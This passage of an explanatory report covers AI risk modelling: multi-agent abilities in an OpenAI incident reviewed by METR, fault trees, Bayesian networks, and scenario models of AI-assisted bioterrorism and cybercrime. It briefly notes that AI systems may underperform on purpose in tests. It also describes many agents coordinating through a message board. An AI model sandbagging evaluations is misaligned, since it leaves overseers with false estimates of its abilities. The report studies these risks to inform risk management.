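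The investigation doesn't establish which of the three factors were essential. METR's team had six days at OpenAI, looked only at activity between July 7 and July 13, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so METR could not rerun that model's part in the events with fewer agents or without the message board.

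Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that groups of AI systems can have abilities that none of their members has alone. The members don't have to be active at the same time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made in breaking into a system. Testers who reset the target system before every run would miss this effect.

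Testers could study group abilities in a closed, simulated network by varying the three factors from the OpenAI case. With two levels of each factor, there are eight combinations. Runs with many agents would be expensive because agents that exchange messages influence one another, so a run with 1,200 agents produces only one independent result. If each agent cost $168, that run would cost about $200,000. More than 50 of OpenAI's agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message, so a first test with a few dozen agents might be enough to show whether they begin to work together.

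## Scenario models: computing risk from the steps to a harm

Tests can measure how often an AI agent completes an attack, but not how many people would try one or how much damage the attacks would do. A scenario model combines all three. It sets out the steps that lead to a harm and computes the harm's probability from the probabilities of those steps, so it can distinguish a harm that requires several factors together from one that requires only one of them, whichever it is.

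Engineers have long used this method to estimate the risk of accidents that are too rare to measure by counting past cases. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975, as the method's first large-scale use.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with a harm and works backwards to its causes, which it joins with gates. Under an AND gate, the harm needs every cause. Under an OR gate, any one is enough. If two causes are independent and have probabilities p and q, the gates give

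AND: p × q  
OR: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q).

Suppose the building manager has a large storeroom. On any given day, there is a 10 percent chance that it contains leaking propane, and the same chance for a flame, an open bottle of bleach and an open bottle of descaler. The tree has an AND gate for each pathway and an OR gate that joins the two:

| Change | Explosion possible | Toxic gas possible | Either |
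|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Propane rises to 50% | 5% | 1% | 6.0% |
| Propane and flames rise to 50% | 25% | 1% | 25.8% |
| Propane and bleach rise to 50% | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |

Raising one factor from 0.1 to 0.5 makes an explosion 5 times as likely, and raising both makes it 25 times as likely. The last two rows each raise two factors by the same amount, so a points score with equal weights would rate them the same, although the tree shows that one is far worse.

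The tree is useful even before anyone estimates a probability, because it lists the sets of causes that are enough to produce the harm. The manager could use that list to give each pathway its own points score.

An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts with one event, such as a leak, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Nuclear engineers combine the two kinds of tree, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

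### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the factors are independent. Suppose a careless contractor works in the storeroom one day in ten. On those days each factor has a 55 percent chance of being present, and on other days a 5 percent chance. Each is still present on 10 percent of days overall, so the manager's four estimates are correct. But the chance of propane and a flame together is

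0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%,

more than three times the 1 percent in the table. The chance of a day with either danger rises from 2.0 to 5.6 percent. The contractor has the same effect as the fall in house prices that raised every borrower's risk at once.

Ignoring this kind of shared cause understates the risk of a harm that needs several steps, but it overstates the chance that at least one of several alternatives will work, which is what an OR gate represents. For example, the chance that the storeroom contains propane, a flame or both is 19 percent if the two are independent, but less than 17 percent with the contractor, because the two are then more often present on the same days.

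A Bayesian network can include the contractor. The network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Each item in the diagram has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Arrows would run from the contractor to each of the four factors, and from propane and flames to "explosion".

The network also updates its estimates when new evidence arrives. If the manager finds a propane leak, the chance that the contractor is at work rises from 10 to 55 percent, and the chance of a flame rises from 10 to 32.5 percent. A points score would add points for the leak but leave the rating for flames unchanged.

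The drawback is the size of the tables. An item with ten yes/no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting good estimates from experts among the main limits of these networks. Modellers often replace a table with a gate, which needs only one number for each cause but rules out any interaction that the gate doesn't represent.

### Reviewing an AI system in pairs

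Assessors still have to find the combinations that go into the diagram. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a workbook that guides them through this search. The workbook divides an AI system and its surroundings into "aspects", which include the system's abilities, specialist knowledge and access to tools, and the parts of society it could harm.

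Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level that is plausible for the system and write out, step by step, how it could lead to harm. In more thorough versions of the assessment, they also check whether any two aspects together create a new risk, amplify an existing one or change its nature. Each pair that does becomes a scenario with its own ratings for likelihood and severity.

Thirty aspects would form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues don't ask assessors to check every group larger than a pair. For larger groups, they rely on known threats and the assessors' imagination. A review of pairs might miss one of their examples, which requires strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system.

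The workbook uses probability ranges instead of exact values, and most likelihood levels span a factor of ten. This avoids false precision but brings back the range compression of a risk matrix, because the likelihoods of two scenarios at the same level can differ almost tenfold. Each group of aspects then gets the rating of its worst scenario. A harmless scenario therefore can't offset a dangerous one, but the rating doesn't reflect how many scenarios there are. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is almost 10 percent, but the group gets the same rating as it would for one of those scenarios alone.

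The workbook was still in initial user testing in 2025. Experts who reviewed it liked how it breaks up complicated scenarios, but their approval is weaker evidence than a record of dangers it found that other methods missed.

### From test results to the risk of an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a much smaller model to work out what certain AI test results would mean for one narrow danger, an epidemic that a lone attacker or a very small group starts on purpose. The model combines six estimates:

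- the number of people with each level of scientific training
- how many of them have the technical skill
- how many would fail because of other obstacles
- how many would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti considered a future AI system that gives substantial help with both the technical work and the planning. Without further safeguards, that help raises the estimated chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 to about 1.0 percent a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

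In this model, the number of people capable of an attack rises about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti judged less likely than trained specialists to attempt one. A score based only on what the AI system can do would not account for how likely each group is to try.

The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range is 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI system and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. The size of the increase is less uncertain than either level of risk, because both calculations use the same estimates for some of the steps, such as the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic. An error in those estimates would move both results in the same direction. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that the system might make no difference.

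Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1 percent without the AI system and 0.6 percent with it. This gives the analysis some support, although people who review a finished model may stay close to its numbers.

Another approach is to ask experts for the final probability directly. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent assuming AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test by early 2026.

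The ability that the test measures may not explain all of this fivefold rise. An AI system that passes the test is probably also better at planning and many other things, so experts who imagined such a system may have raised their estimates for several steps at once. If so, general progress in AI is a shared cause, like the contractor in the storeroom.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, the risk to plan for was therefore 1.5 percent, not 0.3 percent. Their error about timing doesn't prove that they misjudged the chance of an epidemic, which is a different kind of question. That estimate is also harder to check than the forecast about the test, which researchers could check within months, because waiting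 a year can't show whether a probability of 1.5 percent was right.

In the survey, the median expert's estimate was 1.25 percent for a scenario where AI helped half of non-experts with a key technical task. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if governments and companies also adopted safeguards for AI models and for suppliers of biological materials. This drop is plausible if the steps are joined by an AND gate, because a safeguard that blocks one necessary step also protects against people who have become better at the others.

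The survey's results resemble Righetti's but only weakly confirm them. The two studies defined the epidemic and the AI abilities differently, and they are not fully independent because the Institute helped Righetti run a forecasting survey.

### Nine models of cybercrime

The most detailed of these models come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculated the expected annual damage as

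attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They then divided the chance of success into steps the attacker must complete, using a standard catalogue of 14 tactics. To include AI, they asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on a hacking benchmark.

Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the models, discussing their first estimates and then revising them. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts. They turned each real or simulated expert's uncertainty into a range of possible values and drew from those ranges many times to see how the total varied. Each draw used only one expert's numbers, since someone who is too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all of them.

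In seven of the nine models, AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The increases had different causes. AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made attacks more successful or more damaging. In the other two models, the expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' estimates, which assumed that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and used narrower ranges than the original estimates, leaving out some of the worst outcomes.

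The human and simulated experts mostly agreed on the chance that each step would succeed. But the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70 percent lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. In the model that both groups assessed, their estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Modest disagreements between experts can become large when a scenario model multiplies their estimates. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 percent lower than another's, the total would be about 37 times lower. Multiplying the estimates lets the model represent combinations of factors, but it also compounds errors. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the AI systems they called current are now more than a year old.

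If AI improves at two skills that matter for different steps, the models multiply their effects. But they can't directly represent the interaction when one step needs both skills together, because each number in a model depends on only one benchmark, usually with five levels of difficulty. With five levels per benchmark, using two benchmarks would require 25 estimates for each number instead of 5, and three would require 125.

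Scenario models also account only partly for shared causes. Murray and colleagues asked experts for the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did. This is better than treating the steps as independent, but an expert who considers only the previous step will still underestimate some risks. In the storeroom example, this method gives a 1.1 percent chance that propane, a flame and bleach are all present. The true figure is 1.7 percent, because finding two hazards is stronger evidence that the contractor is there than finding one.

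Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, identify a more serious shared cause. Every result depends on tests that may underestimate what AI can do, either because the testers didn't bring out its full abilities or because it underperformed on purpose. Such an underestimate would make every AI-related number too low at once. They expect including this possibility would affect the results more than any other number in the model.

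### Pathways that nobody listed

Scenario models and tools that score each pathway separately can still miss a danger that nobody imagined. SaferAI began with 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, then kept a small set. It favoured attacks that were already common, although it tried to include some new features. Murray and colleagues accept that this selection may leave out new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent acting alone, but argue that those were probably a small part of the risk over the following year.

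Modellers can give an OR gate a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome arises from causes that aren't in the diagram. SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Any other number would have been a guess, and the guess matters most when the listed pathways look safe. If those pathways have a total probability of 0.1 percent and the unlisted ones might have 1 percent, the result depends almost entirely on the leak term.

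More detail can make this problem worse. An expert who estimates the chance that an attacker gets into a network can allow for methods that nobody has written down. If a modeller splits that estimate into three specific methods, the model leaves out any others. A model can also include steps that a real attacker could skip, and each such step with a 50 percent chance of success halves the computed risk. SaferAI therefore leaves out steps that are useful to an attacker but not essential.

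### Cost and audit

A scenario model takes more work than a point score such as NEWS2, which a nurse can calculate in a minute. For the SaferAI model that human experts assessed, each expert had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. SaferAI invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The work also needs repeating, because attackers adapt to new defences and models based on past data soon go out of date, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns.

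Much of this effort comes from the level of detail. The manager's fault tree needs four probabilities, as many as the original points score had weights, and the network with the contractor needs nine. Righetti's model is also small enough for a public web page where readers can enter their own assumptions.

The numbers in a scenario model are often easier to dispute than the weights in a score. The manager can count the days when there is a flame in the storeroom, but nobody can say whether a weight of 2 for flames is true. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one expert and covered only wrong numbers, not missing pathways or shared causes.

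Where there is nothing to count, the numbers come from expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, defends using expert judgement by pointing out that the US nuclear regulator relies on it too. But engineers can usually specify how a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this isn't true of general-purpose AI, which people use in many open-ended settings. They also report that there is no consensus on the best way to model its risks, although the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods.

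*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to help set the thresholds at which AI companies must act. A company could then act on a model whose abilities are each below their own threshold but dangerous together. However, two groups of estimators can differ by more than a factor of ten, so a company close to the limit could stay below it by choosing the more optimistic group. To prevent this, a regulator would need to choose the estimators before anyone sees the result.
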